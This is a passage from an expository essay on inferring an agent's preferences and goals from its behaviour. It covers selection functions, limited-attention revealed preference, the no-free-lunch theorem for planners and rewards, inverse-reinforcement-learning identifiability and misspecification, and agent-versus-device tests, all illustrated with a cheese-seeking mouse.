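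The obvious remedy, removing the forbidden options before the optimiser receives the task, requires a different function, because a function of type (X → R) → P(X) is defined for a fixed set of options X. Commenters who tried to solve this problem found that a function's choices from three options do not determine what it would choose from two. The teacher is an easy case because "above average" makes sense for a class of any size, whereas an arbitrary list of choices comes with no such rule. An agent whose options change therefore needs a family of functions, one for each set of options, and some principle that connects them.

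### Putting the preferences inside the agent

Nardo's own repair, which concerns f and v, makes the payoffs physical outcomes and moves the preferences into the optimiser. Suppose a robot's choice will determine the entire future state of the world. We know that the robot maximises either the number of paperclips or the number of happy humans, but we don't know which.

On what Nardo calls the subjective account, the robot applies argmax to a task we do not know, which might score each option in paperclips or in happy humans. On the objective account, the task is f, the function from options to future worlds, and we may know it. We do not know whether the optimiser that describes the robot returns the options leading to the most paperclips or those leading to the most happy humans. Both accounts make the same predictions.

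Whether an agent has a utility function then becomes something to find out. Nardo counts v as a utility function of an optimiser ψ if, for every task f,

ψ(f) = argmax(v∘f)

A mouse that goes wherever the cheese is, and might go either way if its move makes no difference, has a utility function in this sense, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. A mouse that always goes left does not have one. If it valued cheese and no cheese differently, it would have to go right in some tasks. If it valued them equally, argmax would return both moves in every task, but this mouse only goes left. We could describe the diner as a maximiser by using scores that depended on the whole wine list, but that method doesn't work here because v depends only on the outcome.

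Other optimisers can replace argmax in the equation, and some respond to changes in v that don't affect a maximiser. For example, if a mouse accepts any option with a utility of at least 5, adding ten to every utility could make it accept options it used to refuse. Nardo expects such agents to matter for machine learning. A neural network is not a maximiser when training starts, and if it becomes one, it probably passes through other forms on the way.

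The best of Nardo's four arguments for the objective account is that we can measure its two parts separately. We can find f by studying the grid, or by inspecting the mouse's world model, its internal representation of what its moves lead to. We can find ψ by putting the mouse in different grids and recording what it does. We can't do this with the composite v∘f, because an experimenter can move the cheese but cannot set the scores, which contain the preferences the experiment is meant to discover. Nardo grants that this hardly matters in chess, where we already know that White wants to checkmate Black. But with AI systems, the preferences are a large part of what we don't know.

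Nardo also argues that the objective account fits the physical situation better, since ψ corresponds to the robot and f to its surroundings. On the subjective account, all agents are the same argmax facing different tasks, as if the two mice in the first table were one animal in two places. A third argument is that taking utility payoffs literally suggests that the world contains a thing called utility that every rational agent seeks, so all conflict would be a kind of disagreement. The last argument is that a short table can store a task with a few options and a few physical outcomes, while a real number can take infinitely many digits to store.

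Readers of the post had good answers to the last two. One pointed out that when there are finitely many outcomes, a utility function that needs only finitely many digits can describe any behaviour. For the mouse, +1 and −1 are enough. Another compared utility to the letter n in algebra, which stands for whatever number is meant. Calling something a utility maximiser doesn't specify what it pursues or imply that utility exists in the world. Nardo calls the distinction between the two accounts informal and "somewhat metaphysical".

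The argument from measurement holds up better, but it has limits. Moving the cheese around reveals ψ only if the mouse knows where the cheese is. Physical payoffs don't solve the problem of forbidden options either, because the menu of options is still built into the function. And ψ now combines what the mouse wants with how competently it pursues it, a separate confusion that needs its own treatment.

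### Separating beliefs from preferences

One way to deal with mistaken beliefs is to split the agent into a pair of selection functions, one epistemic and one instrumental. Write X for the menu, Y for the set of outcomes and ΔY for the set of probability distributions over outcomes. A forecast is a function of type X → ΔY, which gives the probability of each outcome for each option. The two parts then have the types

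epistemic part: ((X → ΔY) → ℝ) → (X → ΔY)

instrumental part: (X → ΔY) → X

The epistemic part takes a loss function, which scores forecasts against the observations so far, and returns a forecast. The instrumental part takes that forecast and returns an option. The agent carries out the option and observes the outcome. The loss function then scores the forecast against that outcome, and the cycle repeats.

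Suppose the cheese is on the right and a mouse goes left. The mouse may want the cheese and expect to find it on the left, or it may know where the cheese is and dislike it. If the cheese stays on the right for several trials, a mouse that wants it gets poor scores for its forecast, so it revises the forecast and starts going right, while a mouse that dislikes cheese keeps going left.

The proposal is a sketch that leaves open how the epistemic part learns, and the instrumental part still has a utility function hidden inside it. The product that Escardó and Oliva used for games cannot join the two parts, because it requires both selection functions to have the same kind of payoff, and here the epistemic part works with numbers while the instrumental part works with distributions over outcomes.

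### Options the agent never noticed

An agent can also be wrong about its menu. A mouse that walks past a piece of cheese may dislike it, or may not have seen it. Economists usually infer that somebody who chose x when y was available prefers x to y, a rule called revealed preference. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, object that this rule assumes the person considered y. Somebody who reads only the first page of search results will take the best thing on that page, even if they would have preferred something on the second.

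In their model, the agent notices some part of the menu S, written Γ(S), and chooses the option it likes best from that part. The model specifies a choice for every menu, so it avoids the difficulty with Nardo's fixed X. But if Γ could be anything, the model would fit any behaviour, because one could always say that the agent noticed only the option it chose. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that the same problem arises when choices are random. If the agent may notice just one option at a time, the probabilities of noticing each option can match any pattern of choices, whatever the agent prefers.

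Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add the condition that if the agent does not notice an option, removing it does not change what the agent notices. This is reasonable for people who are unaware that they have missed anything. It also holds for a buyer who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, since removing a more expensive one does not change which three are cheapest.

The condition yields a test for preference. Write c(T) for the agent's choice from a menu T, and T∖y for the same menu without y. Then x is revealed to be preferred to y if, for some menu T,

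c(T) = x and c(T∖y) ≠ x

The agent's choice changed when y became unavailable, so what it noticed must have changed too. That could not have happened if the agent had overlooked y, so it had noticed y and still chose x.

For example, suppose a mouse offered cheese, a nut and a seed takes the cheese. When offered only two of the foods, it takes the cheese over the nut, the nut over the seed, and the seed over the cheese. No ranking of the three foods fits these choices if the mouse notices every food on offer. If it can overlook some, several rankings fit, including the two that Masatlioglu and colleagues give for this pattern.

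| Ranking, best first | Notices when all three are there | Cheese and nut | Nut and seed | Cheese and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, cheese, nut | cheese, nut | both | nut | both |
| Cheese, nut, seed | all three | both | both | seed |

Removing the nut from the full menu changes the choice from cheese to seed, so the mouse had noticed the nut and prefers cheese to it. Removing the seed changes nothing, so the test doesn't determine where the seed ranks. It comes first in one ranking and last in the other. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, enumerated every combination of a ranking and a pattern of attention that fits these four choices and found 11.

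Sometimes the test contradicts what the choices seem to show. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles and a customer who visits only the first, which has room for two products. Products x and y are too bulky to share an aisle, and y always gets a place in the first one, so the customer never buys x while y is in stock and seems to prefer y. With all four products in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the customer buys z. When y sells out, x takes its place and the customer buys x. When z sells out too, the fourth product, t, takes its place and the customer buys t. The change when y sells out shows that the customer prefers z to y, and the change when z sells out shows that they prefer x to z. They therefore prefer x to y, although they never buy x when y is in stock.

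The model is refuted if the preferences it reveals form a cycle. Its weakness is that it cannot infer any preferences from a perfectly consistent agent. If the mouse takes cheese from every menu that includes it, the mouse may like cheese best, or cheese may be the only food it ever notices. Removing another food never changes its choice, so the test never applies.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, measured how much less choices reveal about preferences if people may not consider every option. They used data from a choice experiment with 45 possible comparisons between alternatives. Under the assumption that people consider everything, their choices revealed an average of 63 per cent of the comparisons. Freer and Nosratabadi also applied four models, including limited attention, in which people first narrow down the menu. Under the most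 informative of these, the choices revealed 2 per cent, or about one comparison in 45. Adding the assumption that people always consider at least two options raised the figure to about 20 per cent. That assumption would reveal the whole ranking if the data included a choice from every possible pair, but real data are rarely so complete.

Akgün and Gerasimou found a related trade-off in two experiments in which people chose among four or five alternatives. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking, with every alternative considered. Among the rest, a limited-attention model fitted more people than a model in which people shortlist by one criterion and then choose by another. But random choices would also have fitted the limited-attention model more often, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

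The same question arises when the shopper is an AI system. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers. Most of the models, which are now at least a year old, contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, regardless of how many there were; Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. An agent never compared the businesses it didn't contact with the others, so its choice doesn't show whether it would have liked what they sold. In this market, researchers can at least see which businesses the agent contacted. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to get similar evidence about human shoppers.

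When researchers can observe only an agent's choices, the order of the options can mislead them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether shopping agents of that time selected it. The bias differed widely between models, and telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. Some position effects violate the condition that the test relies on. For example, an agent that looks only at the second item on a list would take the nut from a list of cheese, nut and seed. If the cheese sold out, the other two would move up and the agent would take the seed. By the test, the agent prefers the nut to the cheese, even though it never looked at the cheese.

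## Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Suppose an observer knows what the mouse can do, which options it notices and where each one leads, and has watched it long enough to predict every move. The observer may still not know what the mouse wants, because its behaviour depends both on its goals and on how well it pursues them.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

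The scoring trick that turned the diner into a maximiser also works for behaviour over time. An agent's history is everything that has happened to it so far. After each history, the utility function assigns 1 to the action the agent would take and 0 to every other action. The agent therefore scores 1, the maximum, at every step. A mouse that runs in circles and a robot that only twitches both maximise utility functions of this kind.

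The trick needs a small change if an agent's actions affect how long it keeps acting. If one wrong move kept the mouse in the grid for ten extra steps, it could lose one point on that move and gain ten afterwards. Scoring everything after the first wrong move as 0 removes that incentive.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to argue that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument with two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Shah was objecting to a common line of reasoning about advanced AI, which starts from agents with circular preferences. Someone who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple ends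 up with the same apple and three pennies fewer. A capable agent should avoid such losses, which suggests that it will maximise expected utility, and some readers concluded that it must therefore have goals.

According to the comment, this is technically sound but misses a connection between coherent preferences and goals. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also published a reply to Shah, in which being goal-directed means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Much of the disagreement is about what the utility function may score. If it can score whole histories, even the circular trader may be getting the history it likes best, whereas a function that scores only outcomes rules some behaviour out, as with the mouse that always goes left. Other critics pointed out that training usually rewards results, so it would eliminate circular traders.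 That is a good reason to expect goals, but it comes from how training works and not from the mathematics of utility.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from the fact that people make systematic mistakes. Anyone who infers a person's wants from their actions must therefore also work out how that person gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this second part the planner. Write S for the set of situations and A for the set of actions. Then

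reward function R: S × A → [−1, 1]

policy π: S → A

planner p: (reward functions) → (policies)

The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, along with its biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner p and reward function R form a pair (p, R), which is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so observing more behaviour cannot rule out any compatible pair.

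At least three pairs are compatible with a mouse that always heads for the cheese.

| Planner | Reward for cheese | Reward for no cheese | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | +1 | −1 | goes left | goes right |
| Minimiser | −1 | +1 | goes left | goes right |
| Fixed rule, "go towards the cheese" | 0 | 0 | goes left | goes right |

The minimiser gets negative reward for cheese and is perfectly irrational, so it always takes the action with the lowest reward. The fixed rule returns the same policy for any reward function.

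Pairs like these exist for every policy π. The scoring trick gives a reward function R_π that assigns 1 to the action π takes in each situation and 0 to all others. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward produces π when given R_π, and a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward produces π when given −R_π.

In this small grid, R_π amounts to a reward for cheese because the mouse reaches it in one move. If the cheese were ten steps away, R_π would reward every step along the route, with no extra reward for reaching the cheese. If the mouse wanted cheese but always turned left out of habit, R_π would represent the habit as a desire to go left.

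Describing the mouse as a maximiser or as a minimiser gives the same predictions of its behaviour. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse, because a helper who acted on the minimiser's reward function would take the cheese away.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

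Suppose there are three candidate reward functions: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. The mouse has four deterministic policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4³ = 64 planners and 192 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Once the observer knows that the mouse heads for the cheese in both situations, 48 pairs remain, 16 for each reward function. If all 192 pairs were equally likely at the start, each reward function has a probability of one third both before and after the observation.

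The theorem also limits what a cautious helper can do. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

where V(π, R) is the total reward that π can expect and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy can expect. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the helper can give the mouse cheese or take it away, and scores +1 for doing what the mouse wants and −1 for doing the opposite. The largest possible regret is 2. A helper who always gives cheese risks all of it. One who tosses a coin scores 0 on average, so the regret is 1 whether the mouse likes cheese or not, and no strategy can guarantee less.

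Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The reward function corresponds to what ought to be, and behaviour to what is.

### How this differs from confusing options with values

Two maximisers with opposite tastes can also move alike if the cheese is on a different side for each, but putting both in the same grid tells them apart. The maximiser that likes cheese and the minimiser that dislikes it can be in the same grid, with the same options leading to the same outcomes. They still move alike, and they go on doing so wherever the experimenter puts the cheese. Write f for the function from options to outcomes and v for the utility function, as before. Then for every f,

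argmin((−v)∘f) = argmax(v∘f)

On Nardo's objective account, the planner and the reward are both inside the agent ψ. A record of what ψ does in every possible grid would fully specify it as a function, but would not show whether it maximises utility v or minimises utility −v. We can separate options from values by describing the grid better, but to separate the planner from the reward we need an assumption or evidence other than behaviour.

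### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

A minimiser that hates cheese seems a needlessly odd explanation. When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and with that preference other no-free-lunch results are generally no longer a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

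Their argument starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A few extra lines of code can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the fixed rule with zero reward or the greedy planner with R_π. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits and these steps add at most 50. The fixed rule with zero reward then takes at most 1,050 bits. If a reasonable account of somebody's wants and weaknesses takes 1,500 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the fixed rule at least 2⁴⁵⁰ times as probable as that account.

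Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable account is so much longer. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. One of their reasons is that such an account must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include that difference. They also point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so choosing one set adds information that the policy doesn't contain. And thousands of years of thinking about human rationality have produced no simple method for working out what people want from how they behave.

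These reasons apply far more to people than to the mouse. The mouse never makes a mistake, so "maximise cheese" is a very short account of its behaviour, and simplicity doesn't count against that account. Simplicity doesn't count against the minimiser either, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols. Any reasonable pair therefore has an opposite of about the same complexity.

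The results also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0 and all other pairs are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function, have short programs. This requirement is mild, but it still allows the reasonable and reversed pairs to differ slightly in complexity. If the reversed pair were ten bits longer, the prior would make it about a thousand times less likely. However, nothing guarantees that the reversed pair is longer, and such a small difference in length would be a strange basis for deciding whether somebody enjoys their food.

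### Assuming the agent is nearly rational

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a planner. The simplest choice is a perfect maximiser. A more forgiving one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards, and β measures how reliably it picks the better action. With rewards of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, and β = 1, the mouse heads for the cheese about 88 per cent of the time. This assumption excludes the minimiser and the fixed rule. It does not determine how much the mouse wants the cheese, because doubling the rewards and halving β would give the same 88 per cent.

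The assumption is limited because it allows only random mistakes. If a mouse that wants cheese turns left out of habit every time, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that it wants to go left. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a proposal to treat biases as rational, as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. They object that this would be extremely hard to do and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

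Armstrong and Mindermann prefer to look for what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation could establish. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so observation and a preference for simplicity cannot explain the agreement on their own. Choosing whose assumptions to use is difficult because, on Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence, judgements of rationality vary with culture and even with the order of the questions.

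### Choosing the mouse's surroundings

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour in a single environment is consistent with many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose the environments, as a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze. The paper assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each environment and that its reward depends only on its current state.

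They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability exists because rewards can be rescaled and shifted without changing behaviour. No experiment can remove it, or needs to. Experimental unidentifiability arises when different reward functions would produce the same behaviour in the environment being observed. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. If the mouse goes to y in another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, this shows that it does like y and gives some idea of how much.

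If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh's method removes all the experimental ambiguity, to any desired precision. It first pairs up the squares and lets the mouse choose one from each pair. It then pairs up the chosen squares and repeats this until only the favourite remains. The same procedure finds the least favourite. The mouse then chooses between each remaining square and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose an empty corner is worth 0, a crumb 0.4 and a block of cheese 1. The mouse keeps the crumb when the chance of getting the block is below 0.4 and gambles when it is above. Each round halves the range of possible values, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. For 64 squares, the whole procedure takes about 22 environments.

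Real experimenters can't freely choose where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, to infer rewards that carry over to new tasks.

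No matter how many mazes they build, the experimenter cannot rule out that the mouse is indifferent to everything, because every policy is optimal for a mouse that values all squares equally. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only for agents that are not indifferent. The method also cannot test its assumption that the mouse is rational. If the mouse hated cheese but acted to minimise its reward, the method would identify cheese as its favourite thing, and more mazes would not correct the error.

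### When the assumed planner is wrong

Nobody has a completely accurate planner for a human being, so the practical question is how much damage a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for planners that may return probabilities. Let g be the agent's real planner, R* its real reward function and f the planner that the observer assumes. The observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers a reward function R′ that would explain it:

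f(R′) = g(R*)

If f is the maximiser and g the minimiser, R′ can be exactly −R*. Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes about the planner are harmless. A mistake is harmless in the strict sense if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R*, and in a weaker sense if R′ and R* have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate study the two planners above and a third, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

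| Assumed planner | Real planners that do no harm to the optimal policies | Real planners that do no harm to the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | none but itself | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | only those with a different β |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | no simple description | only those with a different weight on the bonus |

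Assuming Boltzmann rationality is therefore much safer than assuming perfection. If the mouse goes the right way 70 per cent of the time for some reason unrelated to Boltzmann rationality, the observer will still infer that it likes cheese. The assumption does not account for a habit that makes the wrong action the most likely one.

An observer using any of the three planners can infer the wrong reward function if they are mistaken about how the environment works or how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose each step of delay halves the value of food to a mouse, so it takes 4 crumbs now instead of 10 crumbs two steps later. An observer who thinks each step reduces the value by only a tenth will conclude that the later pile is worth less than 5 crumbs.

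Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, which is zero only if the two functions rank all policies the same way. They found that very mild mistakes about the planner can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. When they published their earlier results, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct rewards.

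A transformation called potential shaping helps explain why. It assigns any number Φ to each square and adds γΦ(new square) − Φ(old square) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole journey the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting square. They don't change which policies are better, so the observer can't rule them out with any of the three planners. If Φ is 1,000 for the nest and 0 elsewhere, and the observer uses γ = 0.90 when the true value is 0.89, a hundredth of the 1,000 no longer cancels, so each arrival at the nest seems to be worth an extra 10. A larger Φ would make the error larger.

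The same freedom causes trouble when somebody uses an inferred reward function in a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with the right planner, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, but good results are not guaranteed in a different one. Unlike Amin and Singh, they let the reward depend on the move as well as the square. If the mouse's grid has no tunnel, its behaviour there is compatible with any reward for reaching the cheese through one, so the inferred reward function could assign any value to using a tunnel that somebody digs later.

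## Comparing an agent explanation with a mechanical one

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system has a goal and infers that goal from its behaviour. Given the path of a falling stone, it would return a reward function for the stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the same technique to ask whether it makes sense to treat a system as having a goal at all.

### Describing a system twice

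Orseau and colleagues describe every system both as a device, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each output given the inputs and outputs so far, and as an agent, meaning a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action for that goal. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the agent description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

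Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This network plays at a high level even without search. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The comparison therefore favours calling the network an agent, although it would not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires search.

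The observer does not know which rule or which goal is the right one, so they average over all the candidates. Write x for the inputs and y for the outputs. Then

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over rules d

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over goals u

Here π_u is the nearly optimal policy for goal u. The weights w_d and w_u are prior probabilities, and each set adds up to 1. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds of description, Bayes' theorem gives

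P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The policy π_u takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know the error rate ε either, Orseau and colleagues average over its possible values from 0 to 1.

### A calculation for the mouse

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer watches the mouse ten times, with the cheese five times on each side. The candidate rules are the mouse's four deterministic policies, each with a weight of 1/4. The candidate goals are getting the cheese and avoiding it, each with a weight of 1/2. To simplify the arithmetic, rules and goals have the same error rate, 0.1.

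Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese every time. Under the rule "towards the cheese", the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Under the other three rules it is almost zero, so M_d is about 0.087. Under the goal of getting cheese, the probability is also about 0.35, so M_g is about 0.174. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 0.174 / (0.174 + 0.087), or two thirds.

If the mouse always goes left, M_d is again 0.087. But each goal now predicts five moves correctly and five wrongly, so M_g is about 0.000006, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is less than one in 10,000.

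Watching the first mouse for longer would not raise the figure of two thirds, because the best rule and the best goal predict the same moves. The figure comes from the priors, which give the two goals the same total weight as the four rules, and it would change if different priors were chosen.

| Candidates | Mouse | Probability of an agent after many trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals, four rules | Goes to the cheese | 67% |
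| Ten goals, only one of which fits; four rules | Goes to the cheese | 29% |
| Two goals, plus "be on the left"; four rules | Always goes left | 57% |
| Two goals; a maze with ten junctions, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules | Goes to the cheese | 99.8% |

The last row is the most encouraging for the method. As the surroundings become more complicated, the number of possible rules grows very fast, while the number of plausible goals may stay small.

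Averaging over every error rate includes a mouse that always errs. With only two moves, that mouse always picks the worse one, as the minimiser does, so wanting cheese and hating it remain equally probable. With four moves, a mouse that errs picks at random among the three wrong ones, so its behaviour usually distinguishes the two goals.

### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each of which was a candidate goal. The experimenter steered a triangle through the grid, and the program assessed whether its path looked like an agent's. A device could respond only to its last move and to what lay directly in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic rules, or roughly 10¹⁴.

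The scores in the table are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
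| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. Neither description suits the random path. Giving all four moves equal probability at every step would score 138.6, which is better than both. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, compares a goal's predictions with chance instead of with a rival set of rules.)

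For the path that changes target, Orseau and colleagues modelled an agent that may switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Requiring the agent to keep a single goal is a modest change to the assumed planner, but the agent's score would then be 92.1 and the device description would win instead.

The wall-follower's result depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that people may be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but think the temptation fades once they see the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, the program never compared these two explanations, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

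These demonstrations are clear, but they use hand-made paths rather than systems whose agency was in dispute. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method had been tested only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

### What the prior contributes

For a general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest a simplicity prior like the one Armstrong and Mindermann considered, which gives a weight of 2^−ℓ to a rule or goal whose shortest description takes ℓ bits. This weakens the argument that every system trivially has a goal. The scoring trick still supplies a goal for the wall-follower, but the goal has to specify what the wall-follower does in each situation. If the rule takes 30 bits and the goal "do what that rule does" takes 40, both predict the same behaviour, but the device description is about a thousand times as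 probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of building a planner and its reward into a fixed rule works here too, so the device description of a cheese-seeking mouse is never much longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises computing time, including the time a device spends planning. But their formula doesn't penalise an agent's planning, so everything might now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This would cut the weight of a 10-bit goal to about a thousandth of what it was before, and that of a 40-bit goal to about a trillionth.

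Orseau and colleagues don't derive the factor of two. Their gridworld experiments don't test it, because they gave all four goals equal weight and excluded trivial ones. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. They had not compared the method's results with people's judgements, but thought that doing so would be informative.

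### Checking whether beliefs and goals are consistent

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. They assume that the observer knows how the system works inside, which they call a strong assumption. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which an agent acts for reward in a world it cannot fully see.

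An interpretation map ψ assigns a belief to each internal state m of the system. The belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world. The system counts as solving the POMDP if two conditions hold:

ψ(next state) = Bayesian update of ψ(m), given the action and the new input

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Here ω(m) is the action the system takes in state m, and π* is the optimal policy for someone with that belief.

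Suppose the cheese stays on one side while the mouse sniffs repeatedly. A counter in its brain goes up by one when a sniff points left and down by one when it points right. The mouse goes left if the count is zero or more and right otherwise. If sniffs are correct 80 per cent of the time, a count of 1 can stand for 80 per cent confidence that the cheese is on the left, and a count of 2 for 94 per cent. Bayes' theorem requires this increase, because a second sniff pointing left turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. The mouse always goes to the more likely side, so it meets both conditions.

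The same mouse also meets them under other interpretations. If sniffs are correct only 60 per cent of the time, counts of 1 and 2 stand for a 60 and 69 per cent chance that the cheese is on the left. Or the mouse may hate cheese and believe that sniffs usually point to the wrong side. A count of 1 then means that the left is probably free of cheese, so the mouse goes there.

None of these beliefs has to be true. The conditions concern only the system and the POMDP that the observer uses to interpret it, so the mouse would meet them even in a grid with no cheese. But its belief updates must follow Bayes' theorem exactly, which excludes a mouse whose updates are only roughly right. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that such models give the agent a single set of dynamics and leave out the higher-level dynamics inside it that make it an agent.

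### Every deterministic system fits some goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) returns to outward behaviour and assumes that a theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist then looks for a teleo-environment, an imagined environment with a success signal that the system cannot see. If the system's policy maximises the chance that success occurs at least once, the theorist may attribute to it the goal of success and the belief that it lives in that environment. The goal and belief are attributed as a pair, and usually many pairs fit the same policy.

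A policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. To prove that every deterministic policy qualifies, the theorist can imagine an environment where the first departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. Under this explanation, a mouse that always goes left believes that one step to the right would make it fail. A random policy cannot be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, which are also optimal if the mixture is.

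The second half can fail for agents with limited abilities. Suppose a mouse must take the second turning in a corridor but cannot remember whether it has passed the first. If it always turns, it takes the first turning, and if it never turns, it misses both. If it turns with probability one half at each turning, it succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best it can do without memory. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of this puzzle about an absent-minded driver.

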